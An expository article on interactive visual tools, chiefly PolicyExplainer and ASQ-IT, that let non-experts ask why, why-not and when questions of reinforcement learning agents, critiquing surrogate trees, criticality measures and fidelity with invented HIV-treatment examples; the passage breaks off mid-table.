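# Visual Tools That Let Non-Experts Question Reinforcement Learning Agents in Safety-Critical Work

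## What it means to question a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical score for the result. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its choices to maximize its total score. Researchers have applied the method to video games, driving, robotics, finance, power grids and health care. Training produces a table of numbers or a neural network, and a doctor who inspected either would find no written explanation of why one treatment is better than another.

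Several research groups have built interactive visual tools for people in that doctor's position. The user picks a situation, asks about the agent's choice and gets a chart in reply. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presented PolicyExplainer, which puts three questions on one screen: why the agent takes an action, why it does not take another, and when it takes a given action. What counts as a good answer depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

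### An agent that chooses drugs

One of Mishra and colleagues' test cases is an agent that recommends drugs for a patient with HIV. At each decision, the agent receives six measurements, called features: the patient's uninfected and infected CD4+ T-lymphocytes (white blood cells that the virus attacks), uninfected and infected macrophages (another kind of immune cell), free virus, and immune response. The six values at one moment make up the state. The agent has four actions: no drugs, a protease inhibitor alone, an RT inhibitor alone (the two drugs block different enzymes that the virus needs), or both together. The patient's condition then changes, which puts the agent in a new state, and the agent receives a positive or negative reward depending on the consequences. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns an action to every state.

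Researchers write such a problem down as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. For the HIV agent, this means that the six measurements must contain everything in the patient's history that affects what happens next. If an earlier drug failure leaves no trace in them, the agent cannot take it into account.

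The sum that the agent tries to make large is the return. Over n steps it is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ

With γ at 0.9, each step of delay costs a reward a tenth of its remaining worth. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s now and follows its policy afterwards. Once the agent has good Q-values, the best policy is a short rule:

π\*(s) = argmaxₐ Q\*(s, a)

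In words: choose the action with the highest Q-value. The star marks the best achievable policy and its values, which satisfy an equation that refers to itself:

Q\*(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′)]

An action's Q-value is an average over the states the action could lead to, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. For each state, it counts the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action available there. If the probabilities and rewards are known, a computer can calculate Q-values directly. Otherwise the agent has to estimate them from experience, and Mishra and colleagues trained a neural network to do so for the HIV case. A Q-value on a screen is therefore the agent's forecast, measured in units of reward. It can be wrong, and it is not the probability that the patient will recover.

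An invented example shows the rule at work. Suppose that treatment lasts three steps and that outcomes are certain.

| Action now | Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Return with γ = 0.9 | Return with γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drugs | 5, 1, 1 | 6.71 | 5.24 |
| Both drugs | 2, 6, 6 | 12.26 | 3.44 |

With γ at 0.9 the agent prescribes both drugs, although withholding them scores better today. With γ at 0.2 it withholds them.

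### Reasons that lie in the future

A program that labels an image or email makes one decision, which can be explained by finding the features of the input that produced it. LIME is a technique for explaining such programs, called classifiers. Mishra and colleagues set out to see whether something similar would work for an agent that makes a sequence of decisions, and LIME inspired the method they used in PolicyExplainer.

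The table shows why this is harder. The patient's six measurements are the same in both columns, but the decision changes because the discount factor, which is not a patient measurement, is different. An accurate list of the measurements that lead the agent to prescribe both drugs may still omit that the agent gives up reward now for reward at steps two and three. Someone who asks "Why both drugs?" may therefore want to know which circumstances triggered the choice or what gain the agent expects from it, and an answer to one can leave the other unanswered.

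Watching a single moment is not enough to tell why an agent acted as it did. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes an agent trained on the video game Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and a river to reach the top of the screen. The agent sometimes hopped downwards for no apparent reason. Such a hop could be a detour around a car or a defect in the policy, and a viewer can tell which only by seeing the moves before and after it.

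A disagreement with an agent also has more possible sources. A physician who objects to the recommended drug combination may think the agent has misjudged how the virus will respond. Or she may accept the forecast but object to the reward function, which a person chose and which might penalize side effects too lightly. An explanation that covers only today's measurements can't help her tell which of the two she disagrees with.

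### Three questions and the answers they need

The question "Why this action?" is about one state. The answer is usually a condition, meaning a set of ranges that this patient's features fall into and under which the agent takes this action, such as "infected lymphocytes above one threshold and immune response below another". If the condition omits free virus, the physician also learns that the agent's choice did not depend on it, given that the rest of the condition held.

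"Why not that one?" adds a foil, the alternative that the person had in mind. The answer should contrast the two actions, and it can leave out everything they have in common. Suppose the agent recommends both drugs and the physician would have given only the protease inhibitor. She needs to know which features led the agent to choose both drugs over one. A counterfactual is one way to show her. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes this as finding which part of the input must change for the output to change. For example, the agent would have left out the second drug if the immune response had been stronger. Many plain "why" questions probably carry an unspoken foil, since people seldom ask about a choice they would have made themselves.

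Answering "When is this action taken?" requires a general pattern, a description of the regions of the state space in which the agent takes the action, rather than an explanation of one patient's case. It is hard to make this description both brief and complete. An agent may withhold drugs under dozens of separate conditions, and a screen that shows only the most common ones will be easy to read but will leave out unusual patients. Readers can judge how much of the pattern they are seeing from the explanation's coverage, which is the number or share of states to which it applies.

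The first two questions call for local explanations, which concern particular decisions, and the last calls for a global one, which concerns the policy. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, divides methods more finely, into those that explain the policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. None of the three questions is directly about a sequence, meaning what the agent will do next and what outcome it expects, although the drug example suggests that the reason for a decision often lies there.

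### Where the questions come from

People were asking medical software "why" in the 1970s. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford, advised physicians on infections by applying rules that its builders had collected from experts. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, the explanation feature began as a debugging command, RULE, which Edward Shortliffe added to display the LISP code of the rule in use. The team saw that translating the rule into English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician, and by 1973 MYCIN could print the translation. Over the next two years, Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

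*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established (a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen) and prints the rule that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY shows the goal behind that goal, and HOW shows the evidence for any of the facts. WHY here covers only why the program requests a piece of information, not why it recommends a treatment. The designers' list of questions that such a system should handle also included why it had failed to make a certain decision. MYCIN answered that question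 by showing what had blocked the rules that would have led to that decision, an early form of "why not" explanation.

Mishra and colleagues cite two sources for the modern trio of "why", "why not" and "when" questions. They credit Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, with finding that people most often ask intelligent systems "why" and "why not". This overstates what the study can support because, as its title indicates, it tested whether such explanations make a system easier to understand, not how often people ask for them. The study is a good reason to build answers to both questions, but it does not show whether a nurse or a controller would ask them first. The "when" question has a precedent in robotics. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy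 Explanation*, built algorithms that let robots describe their policies and answer general and targeted queries from human collaborators.

### Explaining a policy that contains no rules

MYCIN ran on rules, so it could explain itself by printing them. Amitai and colleagues point out that such explanations are harder to provide for current systems, which do not use a logic-based representation. A neural network trained to estimate Q-values, for example, has no rules to print.

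Developers can train an agent from the start in a readable form, such as a set of rules, which researchers call intrinsic explanation. The alternative is post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training and leaves the agent unchanged. A common post-hoc method is to train a surrogate, a simpler, readable model that learns to copy the agent's choices. The user reads the surrogate while the agent continues to make the decisions.

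The quality of the copy therefore matters a great deal. It is usually measured by fidelity, the share of states in which the surrogate chooses the same action as the agent. A surrogate with 99 per cent fidelity over 1,000 states picks a different action in ten of them, and the percentage does not show whether those ten are routine cases or the sickest patients. A surrogate can also choose the same actions as the agent for different reasons. If two measurements rise and fall together, for example, it can reproduce every choice using the one that the agent ignores.

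MYCIN's builders ran into a further limit that copying the agent more accurately will not remove. Their rules lacked what they called support knowledge, the mechanism or association that makes a conclusion follow from its premises. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* calls this lack particularly severe in teaching, where the user does not already know the rules. A surrogate's conditions have the same weakness. A physician can see from them when the agent gives both drugs, but she has to supply the medical reason from her own knowledge, if she has it.

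### Who is asking, and for what

"Non-expert" covers people with little in common. Mishra and colleagues applied the label to both computer science graduate students and HIV researchers, because neither group knew reinforcement learning. A lay user has no training in reinforcement learning and no special knowledge of the task. With good explanations, a lay user may learn to predict what the agent will do, but has no independent basis for calling a treatment wrong. A domain practitioner, such as a clinician or an air traffic controller, has that basis. A clinician may reject an answer that a student found perfectly clear if its threshold makes no clinical sense, so results from one group are weak evidence about the other.

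Practitioners are also responsible for what they do with the advice. The MYCIN team argued for explanation partly because a physician who acts on a program's recommendation is morally and legally responsible for the result, and therefore needs to see why the recommendation suits the patient. A hospital's incident reviewer, a regulator, a court or the patient may also need to judge a decision months after it was made, whatever the law entitles each of them to know. To explain that decision to them, somebody must have kept the state as the agent received it, the version of the policy then in use and, ideally, what the clinician saw on the screen. A tool that explains only the current policy is of little help to them.

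For anyone who has to act on an agent's advice, the aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the agent when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. This is different from trusting or liking the tool. When the MYCIN project surveyed 200 physicians, high-quality explanation was the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system, but this is evidence of what physicians will accept, not of how appropriately they rely on it. If an agent is right in 80 cases out of 100, a clinician who always follows it makes 20 errors. An explanation that persuades her every time removes her doubts without preventing any of those errors. A useful explanation lets her catch some of the 20 errors without rejecting as many of the 80 correct recommendations. Amitai and colleagues cite earlier research in which interaction and exploration reduced over-reliance on AI, which gives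 some reason to expect tools that people can question to help more than fixed explanations.

### States that a person can read

All of this requires the state to be described in terms that the person asking understands. Mishra and colleagues explicitly assume that each state is a list of features and that the domain expert using the tool can understand every one of them. Blood counts, positions, speeds and voltages meet this requirement, but the individual pixels of a camera image don't, because a condition on the brightness of a single pixel explains nothing to the user. They left pixel-based tasks out of their tests and described learning readable features from images as an open problem.

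Someone can sometimes do the translation by hand. In *ASQ-IT*, a domain expert chooses predicates in advance, such as "car on the left" for the frog. Users can build queries only from those predicates, so their queries cannot reveal anything else the agent responds to. Free text is also hard to translate, because no short list of named quantities describes a passage. The conditions and contrasts described here therefore do not carry over without further work to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which developers have trained using reinforcement learning from human feedback.

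Readability also depends on the reader. An immunologist understands the quantity "infected macrophages", but a lay user can read the label and number and still not know whether a high value is good.

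## Formative studies: what people want to ask, and the screens built for them

Designers use formative studies to learn, before building anything, which quantities an immunologist can read or what a nurse would ask about a treatment. *Complex Cognition* (2026), which deals with the design of visual analytics systems, separates requirement analysis from evaluation. Designers first gather users' needs from the literature or from interviews, questionnaires and observation, then test a prototype against those needs. Early interviews may reveal that physicians compare drugs by their side effects, and which words they use to describe them, though the findings depend on whom the designers ask. Because nobody has used an explanation at this stage, the interviews cannot show whether one leads physicians to better decisions.

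### Requirements from three researchers

Mishra and colleagues drew up four requirements for PolicyExplainer after emailing and surveying three reinforcement learning researchers, each with at least four years of experience, and reading recent papers on making agents easier to interpret. The tool should give an overview of the states, the policy and the expected rewards, and show each state in a form that means something to the reader. It should also let users question the agent and choose how much of an explanation to see.

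Several of the researchers said that understanding a policy requires moving around the state space and seeing which actions the agent takes where. They also wanted to inspect single states. A robot's state on a grid is easy to show by drawing the grid, but a patient's state is harder to show because blood values have no natural picture. The last requirement exists because a full list of the conditions for an action could overwhelm the user.

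No clinician, lay user or other non-expert took part at this stage, and the students and HIV researchers joined only later, to evaluate the tool. The three researchers could describe what they look for in a policy, but they could only guess what a clinician would look for. Someone checking whether training has worked clearly needs an overview of hundreds of states, but a physician treating one patient may have no use for it. One of the HIV researchers later suggested that the tool show confidence values instead of Q-values, a preference that a few early interviews might have revealed.

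The evidence for this choice of questions is also narrow. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) focuses on "why" and "why not" too, but it relies on the same study by Lim and colleagues, so its agreement with PolicyExplainer is not independent evidence of what users ask.

### The PolicyExplainer screen

PolicyExplainer's screen has eight linked panels. Two bar charts come first and show how often the agent takes each action and how often it receives each reward. Each action has its own colour, which the other panels also use.

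The policy map shows each state as a circle, coloured by the action the agent takes there. An algorithm reduces the features of each state (six in the HIV case) to two coordinates, so that similar states tend to lie close together. A cluster of one colour suggests that the agent treats similar patients alike, and a lone circle of another colour is worth checking.

Another panel lists the states in order of criticality, a measure of how much the choice of action matters. A red box beside each state shows its criticality, from very high to very low. The user slides a selection window along the list, and the states inside the window appear in two other panels.

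One of these is a parallel-coordinates chart, which has a vertical axis for each feature and a line for each state. The line crosses each axis at the state's value for that feature, so if two patients differ only in free virus, their lines meet at every axis except that one. For tasks in physical space, the user can switch to a picture of the scene. Clicking a state draws its trajectory as a chain of coloured circles, one for each step from that state to the goal.

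The other panel shows a row of small rectangles, or swatches, for each state. Each swatch stands for an action, and its shade gives the action's Q-value. A coloured border marks the action that the agent chooses. This is where the user asks questions:

- Clicking the bordered swatch asks why the agent takes that action.
- Dragging from the bordered swatch to another asks why the agent does not take the second action, which becomes the foil.
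- Clicking an action's icon at the left of the panel asks when the agent takes it.

PolicyExplainer answers in the explanation panel with a flowchart of conditions, which it takes from a decision tree trained to copy the policy. Each relevant feature has a dotted line labelled with a range of values, and a coloured band links the ranges that must all hold. The band's thickness shows how many states satisfy the conditions. A "why not" answer has two bands, one for each action, which share some features and differ on others. A "when" answer lists the three conditions that apply to the most states. A pie chart shows the coverage, and the panel sometimes also shows a subgoal, such as picking up a passenger.

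The gestures are simple, but the swatches take some learning. In another test case, a taxi on a five-by-five grid loses a point for every step and gains 20 for delivering its passenger. Mishra and colleagues describe a state in which the passenger is south of the taxi and the Q-value of driving south is barely higher than those of driving north or east. The values are close because a wrong turn adds only two steps, one away and one back. A newcomer could easily read the similar shades as a sign that the agent is unsure, although its policy is to drive south every time.

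### A robot that carries one box

People often look for an explanation when an agent surprises them, even if it is acting optimally. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that they tend to ask a "why not" question. Mishra and colleagues' StackBot case is built around such a surprise. A robot on a four-by-four grid has to bring two boxes to a goal square. It has room for both, but the trained agent only ever carries one. The agent loses a point for each step and gains 20 for picking up a box, 350 for delivering one, and 500 when both have arrived.

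The case follows a fictional user, Gary, who does not know about this habit. He starts with the overview panels, picks out a group of similar states and looks at the trajectory from one of them. The robot, already holding a box, reaches the square with the second box and continues to the goal without picking it up. Gary finds the state where this happens, number 4950, and loads it into the swatch panel. The Q-value of picking up the box is only slightly lower than that of moving east, the action the robot takes.

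Gary drags from "move east" to "pick up box". According to the answer, the robot moves east when either box lies to the left of the goal and the robot has room for one more. It picks up a box when it is on the same square as the box and has room for two, meaning it is holding nothing. To check whether this holds everywhere, he clicks the icon for picking up a box, and the "when" answer shows that it does.

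Mishra and colleagues conclude that Gary now understands why the robot left the second box behind. He has found that the robot never picks up a box while holding one, so he can predict that it will do the same again. But this rule is only a more exact description of the behavior that surprised him, and he still does not know why training produced it.

The rewards do not explain the robot's behavior either. It earns the same for its pickups and deliveries either way, but leaving a box behind requires a second trip, so carrying both boxes should score higher unless the agent discounts future rewards steeply. Mishra and colleagues describe the robot as cautious, but its Q-values may be slightly wrong, since it learned them by approximation. Gary's answers do not show whether the cause is caution or error, which a warehouse manager would want to know.

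The case shows that a user can get from a surprise to a rule using the screen. It is less clear that a real newcomer would find how, because the designers wrote the case and knew which of several thousand states Gary needed.

### Ranking the states

A tool with thousands of states has to suggest where to look. PolicyExplainer does this with criticality, which is the highest Q-value in a state minus the average over all N actions:

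C(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/N) Σₐ Q(s, a)

If four actions have Q-values of 10, 8, 2 and 0, the average is 5, so the criticality is 10 − 5 = 5. By its own estimates, the agent would lose five points on average if it picked an action at random instead of the best one.

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses a closely related measure to choose moments for video summaries of an agent. It subtracts the lowest Q-value from the highest, which gives 10 in this example. The paper illustrates the idea with a car journey. Missing a turn in a city hardly matters if the next one leads to a similar arrival time, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, so a summary should include the exit.

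In a test on a Pac-Man game, the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm calculated the importance of states as they came up in 50 simulated games and kept clips of the five most important moments. Each clip lasted 40 steps, including ten after the key moment, so that viewers could see what led up to the decision and what followed. In an experiment, participants picked the better agent more often with these summaries than with random clips or clips from the start of play.

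*I Don't Think So* (2021), which compares agents by where they disagree, uses a later variant that subtracts the second-highest Q-value from the highest. The choice of formula can reverse the order of two states:

| Q-values in the state | Best minus average (PolicyExplainer) | Best minus worst (HIGHLIGHTS) | Best minus second best (variant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 2, 0 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 6.75 | 9 | 9 |

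HIGHLIGHTS ranks the first state highest because it contains the worst option. The other two measures rank the second state highest because only one of its actions is good. If the states were patients and the actions were drugs, a physician might well care more about the second patient, who has only one acceptable drug. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure has significant limitations, including its sensitivity to the number of possible actions.

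They also found that the most important moments can look alike, which wastes space in a short summary. Their second algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. This lets the summary keep situations that are less important but different. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still used HIGHLIGHTS summaries as the baseline in its user study.

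Two other papers question whether large gaps between Q-values mark the moments people need to see. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the HIGHLIGHTS measure to a small Pac-Man game, and the measure selected positions right beside the food. The gap is large there because the player either eats the food or turns away, but nobody needs guidance at that point. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the measure picks out trajectories that show the agent's best performance, and argues that people also need to see other kinds of moments to understand an agent's limitations.

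A more basic problem for safety-critical work is that all of these formulas use the agent's own Q-values. If the agent wrongly estimates that four treatments are equally good, the state scores zero on every measure, even if one of the treatments would kill the patient. A user who works down PolicyExplainer's list from the top will reach that state last.

In the HIV case she may never come to it, because the six measurements vary continuously and the tool can't list every possible state. Mishra and colleagues used the HIGHLIGHTS measure to select the 568 most important states that the agent had encountered, and loaded only those. The pie chart in the explanation panel therefore shows coverage of the selected states. A coverage of one half means 284 of them, and doesn't measure the share of patients to whom the explanation would apply.

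### From free text to menus

PolicyExplainer's users choose from questions its designers picked. Amitai and colleagues let people write their own questions in the pilot studies for ASQ-IT, a tool that finds video clips of an agent that match a user's query. They asked participants which of the agent's behaviours they would consider problematic or positive, and which they would be curious to see.

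The replies included "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" and "The Frog can jump longer". A person can guess what these mean, but a search program needs a minimum length for the wait and something to compare the jump with. The replies also varied widely in detail. Amitai and colleagues concluded that free text showed what interested people but was often too ambiguous for a formal system.

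They then taught participants to type queries into a template with a start state, an end state, and optional states or restrictions in between. For example, "The frog crosses the river without turning back" became a start before the river, an end above the river, and a ban on the action "down". Participants wrote clearer queries with the template. To reduce typing errors and mental effort, Amitai and colleagues then replaced the text boxes with drop-down menus. The program translates the menu settings into a logical formula.

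The pilot studies also helped determine which terms the menus offer. For a car on a motorway, participants often asked about its lane and its position relative to other cars, so the menus include both. A designer working without such studies could easily choose the wrong terms.

The menus for the motorway allow 30,000 different queries, and those for the frog more than ten billion, but all of these combine a fairly small set of descriptions. Part of the gain in clarity came from dropping questions that participants wanted to ask. One participant had written "The Frog gets across the obstacle the fastest", which compares one run with another, and no combination of a start, an end and a restriction can express that. An earlier version also let users name a state along the way, such as a car that moves from lane 1 to lane 4 and back again, but the final menus leave this out.

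The pilots also do not show whether people would rather see clips or ask "why", because the prompts were about behaviours and participants naturally replied with behaviours.

### Asking practitioners and business consultants

In *AutoDOViz*, Weidele, Afzal and colleagues (2023) describe a tool that automates much of the work of building reinforcement learning agents for business problems such as scheduling and inventory. Before designing it, they held interviews at IBM with six practitioners of decision optimization, the field that develops mathematical methods for such problems. Five of the six had more than 20 years of experience. All six called for explanations and interactive visualizations to help the people involved in a project follow the system and communicate with one another.

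Weidele and colleagues also spoke to eight business consultants, in industries from agriculture to oil. In the last of six questions, they explained reinforcement learning through examples, including self-driving cars and chess, and asked which decisions in the consultant's industry would be worth automating. The automotive specialist suggested self-driving cars and had to be pressed for another idea. Overall, the answers to questions about reinforcement learning were less usable than those from general conversation about AI.

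One of the nine resulting requirements was to explain the training process to non-technical users. Weidele and colleagues inferred this from the consultants' limited understanding of how training methods differ. The guess is reasonable, but a consultant who does not know how an agent learns may not need to know, and might prefer to hear what the agent will do with her client's stock.

Showing people sample explanations avoids some of this difficulty, because they don't have to imagine their own. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) showed 82 participants explanations of an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. Participants tended to prefer explanations of the agent's policy to explanations of its next action. This was a pilot survey about a toy problem, and it measured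 preference rather than understanding. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that people most want explanations of single decisions, the subject of "why" and "why not" questions.

### Tools for developers and for learners

Most visual tools for reinforcement learning are built for experts. Saulières, whose survey covers papers up to 2024, lists five visual toolkits and describes all except PolicyExplainer as debugging aids for experts. Visual analysis is also the least researched of the four ways of explaining a policy that he distinguishes, with only ten papers.

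Mishra and colleagues compare their tool with the same four. MDPVis lets developers experiment with a simulator to find faults in a Markov decision process. DQNViz shows the training, on Atari video games, of a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. DRLViz displays the internal memory of agents that carry information from one step to the next. DynamicsExplorer helps developers examine a robot's policy under different physical dynamics.

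A developer uses a specialist tool to find out what is wrong with an agent and how to fix it. A clinician has to decide now whether to follow the agent, and a picture of its memory will not help her unless she knows how to read it. But specialist tools can handle some states that PolicyExplainer cannot. DQNViz, for instance, works with games whose states are images, because a developer can look at the image itself and does not need a list of named features.

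More recent tools for people new to reinforcement learning mostly serve other purposes. *UNIPO* (Cho, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that explains the algorithms used to fine-tune language models to students and AI practitioners. In one example, a model answers a simple arithmetic problem correctly several times but learns nothing, because the algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer against the others in its group and all the answers are equally correct. This teaches students how training works, but it does not explain an agent's decisions in a task. Cho and colleagues drew their design goals from earlier tools and the literature, and illustrated the website's use with two hypothetical users.

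*MyoInteract* (2026) lets designers set up and train simulated people, with modelled bodies, to try out interfaces. Eight of its 12 workshop participants were novices in reinforcement learning, and participants generally found the tool intuitive. One participant asked for a way to link the training metrics to the agent's visible behaviour, which suggests that the results could still be hard to interpret even when training was easy. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has people answer questions rather than ask them, by exploring and comparing an agent's behaviours so that it can learn from their judgements.

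None of these three tools explains why an agent made a particular decision. ASQ-IT (2025) comes closer because lay users can search for the behaviour that puzzles them, but its clips show only what the agent did, so viewers have to work out why themselves.

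## Computing answers from rules and nearby states

PolicyExplainer takes its answers from a surrogate decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on a state's features. Mishra and colleagues chose a tree because it is easy to trace which features and value ranges lead to a given result.

### From a policy to a rule

To fit the tree, a program starts with a list that pairs each state's features with the action the agent takes there. It looks for the test, such as "is the virus count below 100?", that best separates the actions, and splits the list accordingly. It then repeats the search within each part. Each branch ends in a leaf labeled with one action.

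The list contains no Q-values, rewards or later states, so the tree's rules cannot include the agent's estimate of an action's future gain.

Each state follows exactly one path from the top of the tree to a leaf. To turn the path into a rule, the program starts with the full range of values for every feature and narrows the ranges at each test. If a path tests the virus count twice, the program merges the two results into one range. The rule omits features that the path never tests.

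The program handles the three questions as follows:

- **Why this action?** It returns the rule for the state's own path.
- **Why not the foil?** It searches the list for the closest state in which the agent takes the foil, and shows the rules for both states.
- **When this action?** It finds every leaf that carries the action, counts the listed states that end in each, and returns the rules for the three leaves with the most.

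### One patient, three answers

An invented tree with two features, virus count V and immune response I, is enough to show all of this. It has four leaves:

| Virus count V | Immune response I | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | Any | No drugs |
| 100 to below 200 | Below 5 | Both drugs |
| 100 to below 200 | 5 or more | Protease inhibitor only |
| 200 or more | Any | Both drugs |

A patient has V = 150 and I = 8. The first two tests show that V is at least 100 and below 200, and the third shows that I is at least 5, so she reaches the third leaf, where the agent gives the protease inhibitor alone.

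The answer to "Why the protease inhibitor only?" is that V is between 100 and 200 and I is at least 5. "When does the agent give the protease inhibitor only?" has the same answer, because only one leaf has that action. If the physician asks when the agent gives both drugs, she gets two rules: V of 200 or more, or V from 100 to below 200 with I below 5.

To answer "Why not both drugs?", the program needs the tree and a nearby patient who would receive both. Suppose the list contains two such patients, one with V = 150 and I = 1 and the other with V = 200 and I = 8.

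### Which patient is nearest?

Mishra and colleagues measure closeness by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. With two features it is

d = √((V₁ − V₂)² + (I₁ − I₂)²)

They mention no scaling of the features beforehand, and in this example the scale decides the answer:

| Patient who would get both drugs | Raw distance | Distance with V ÷ 100 and I ÷ 10 | Rule that the physician would see |
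|---|---|---|---|
| V = 150, I = 1 | 7 | 0.7 | V from 100 to below 200, and I below 5 |
| V = 200, I = 8 | 50 | 0.5 | V of 200 or more |

Using the raw numbers, the physician learns that her patient would have received both drugs if the immune response had been weaker. After scaling, she learns that a higher virus count would have had the same effect. Both statements are true of this tree, but they point her to different laboratory results, and the screen would not show that the choice between them was arbitrary. Even changing the units could change the answer. If the laboratory reported the virus count in thousands, the raw distance to the second patient would fall from 50 to 0.05.

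This matters less on StackBot's grid, where rows and columns share a unit. The HIV agent's features combine cell counts, free virus and immune response, so using them together means choosing their relative weights, even if the choice is to leave the numbers as they are.

Even after scaling, the answer depends on which states are in the list. If the list included a third patient with V = 150 and I = 4, her scaled distance would be 0.4, and the answer would switch back to the immune response.

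One alternative is to learn the weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, needed to find similar patients with low blood pressure in intensive care. They define the similarity of two patients x and x′ as

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖w ⊙ x − w ⊙ x′‖²)

where w holds one weight for each feature and ⊙ multiplies the features by their weights. Identical patients score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they differ. The program adjusts the weights until similar patients tend to have received the same treatment, so a measurement that has little to do with treatment counts for little. Patients are neighbours if they score at least 0.95.

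The same approach could give PolicyExplainer a more defensible distance measure if the weights were chosen to predict the agent's actions instead of the clinicians'. A drawback of the approach is that it also gives a low weight to measurements that clinicians wrongly ignore.

### What 99 per cent fidelity measures

Mishra and colleagues report that the tree matches the agent in at least 99 per cent of states in each of their three test cases, and conclude that the explanations are highly accurate. At that rate, the tree could differ from the agent in up to five of the 568 listed HIV states. A physician who asked "why" in one of those states would receive a rule for an action the agent did not take.

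Mishra and colleagues deliberately overfitted the tree, letting it follow the listed states as closely as possible. Overfitting is normally a fault because a tree can keep splitting until every state has its own leaf and match the list perfectly without finding any pattern. The researchers argue that they needed no testing or validation because they had the entire state space and the policy. This is a good argument for the taxi on its small grid, since no unseen state can turn up later.

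It does not carry over to the HIV agent, because the 568 listed states are only a selection from a continuous space. A new patient's six values will almost certainly not match any listed state, and the 99 per cent figure does not estimate how often the tree and the agent would agree on such patients.

The thresholds are a particular worry. Suppose the list has no patients between one with V = 150, who gets the protease inhibitor, and one with V = 230, who gets both drugs. Any threshold between those two values fits the list perfectly. Tree-fitting programs commonly choose the midpoint, so the explanation panel would print 190, although the agent might switch at 160 or 225.

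Selecting states by the gap between their best and worst Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, could make this worse. If an agent had only two actions, the gap would be zero where it switches from one to the other, so the selection would drop the states that show where the threshold lies. With four actions the effect is weaker, because the gap can stay large when two drugs are equally good but a third is much worse.

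A better test would be easy to run because the agent is a program. Its designers could generate several thousand new patient states, run both the agent and the tree on each, and report how often their actions match.

Even then, fidelity would count every disagreement equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) proves that this can rank two copies of an agent in the wrong order. Its example is essentially a corridor in which the agent starts in the middle, walks left and, one square before the end, steps down to collect a reward of, say, 30. A reward of 29.5 waits at the right-hand end. Fidelity ranks a copy that always goes left above one that always goes right, because the first matches the agent everywhere on its route except at the step down, while the second contradicts it at almost every square. Yet the copy that goes right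 collects 29.5, and the other collects nothing.

Bastani and colleagues address this by weighting each mistake by how much reward it could lose, using the agent's Q-values. A tool could report this weighted figure next to plain fidelity, though any errors in the Q-values would make it less accurate.

### The same choices for different reasons

A tree can agree with the agent about every recorded patient and still test the wrong one of two linked measurements. For example, the agent might use the free virus count, while every recorded patient has exactly half as many infected cells as free virus. Testing whether infected cells are below 100 then sorts these patients the same way as testing whether free virus is below 200. Both trees have a fidelity of 100 per cent, so the fitting program has no basis for choosing between them.

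The difference appears when free virus and infected cells no longer rise and fall together. A new patient has taken a drug that clears free virus quickly but leaves infected cells behind, so she has V = 80 and 110 infected cells. The agent gives no drugs because her free virus is low, but the tree that tests infected cells predicts that it will give both. A physician who relied on the tree's rules would have been watching infected cells when the agent's decision depended on free virus.

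Designers can check for this by changing one feature, holding the others fixed and running the agent again. If the agent's choice changes with free virus but never with infected cells, the rule should include free virus. PolicyExplainer does not include this step because it fits the tree only to the states on the list. However, some altered patients will have combinations of values that never occurred in training, and the agent's choices for them may be erratic.

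*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the same concern about standard attribution methods, which score features by their apparent influence on a decision. It describes their explanations as correlational and warns that they may not reflect causal mechanisms. It proposes learning a structural causal model, a set of equations for how the quantities in the environment affect one another, alongside the policy. The resulting explanations had, on average, 82 per cent lower variance across states than random attributions. Random attributions are an easy baseline to beat, and a stable explanation can still be wrong. A causal model can describe how the virus affects infected cells, but that is a different question from which of the two the agent responds to, and a physician could need both answers.

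### Counting states and counting patients

The "when" answer has a separate problem. Mishra and colleagues want it to show the most frequent cases in which the agent takes an action, but their program counts each listed state once, whether one patient reaches it or a thousand do.

Suppose that four leaves prescribe both drugs, and that someone has recorded how often each applies in 1,000 such prescriptions:

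| Leaf | Listed states | Prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 20 |
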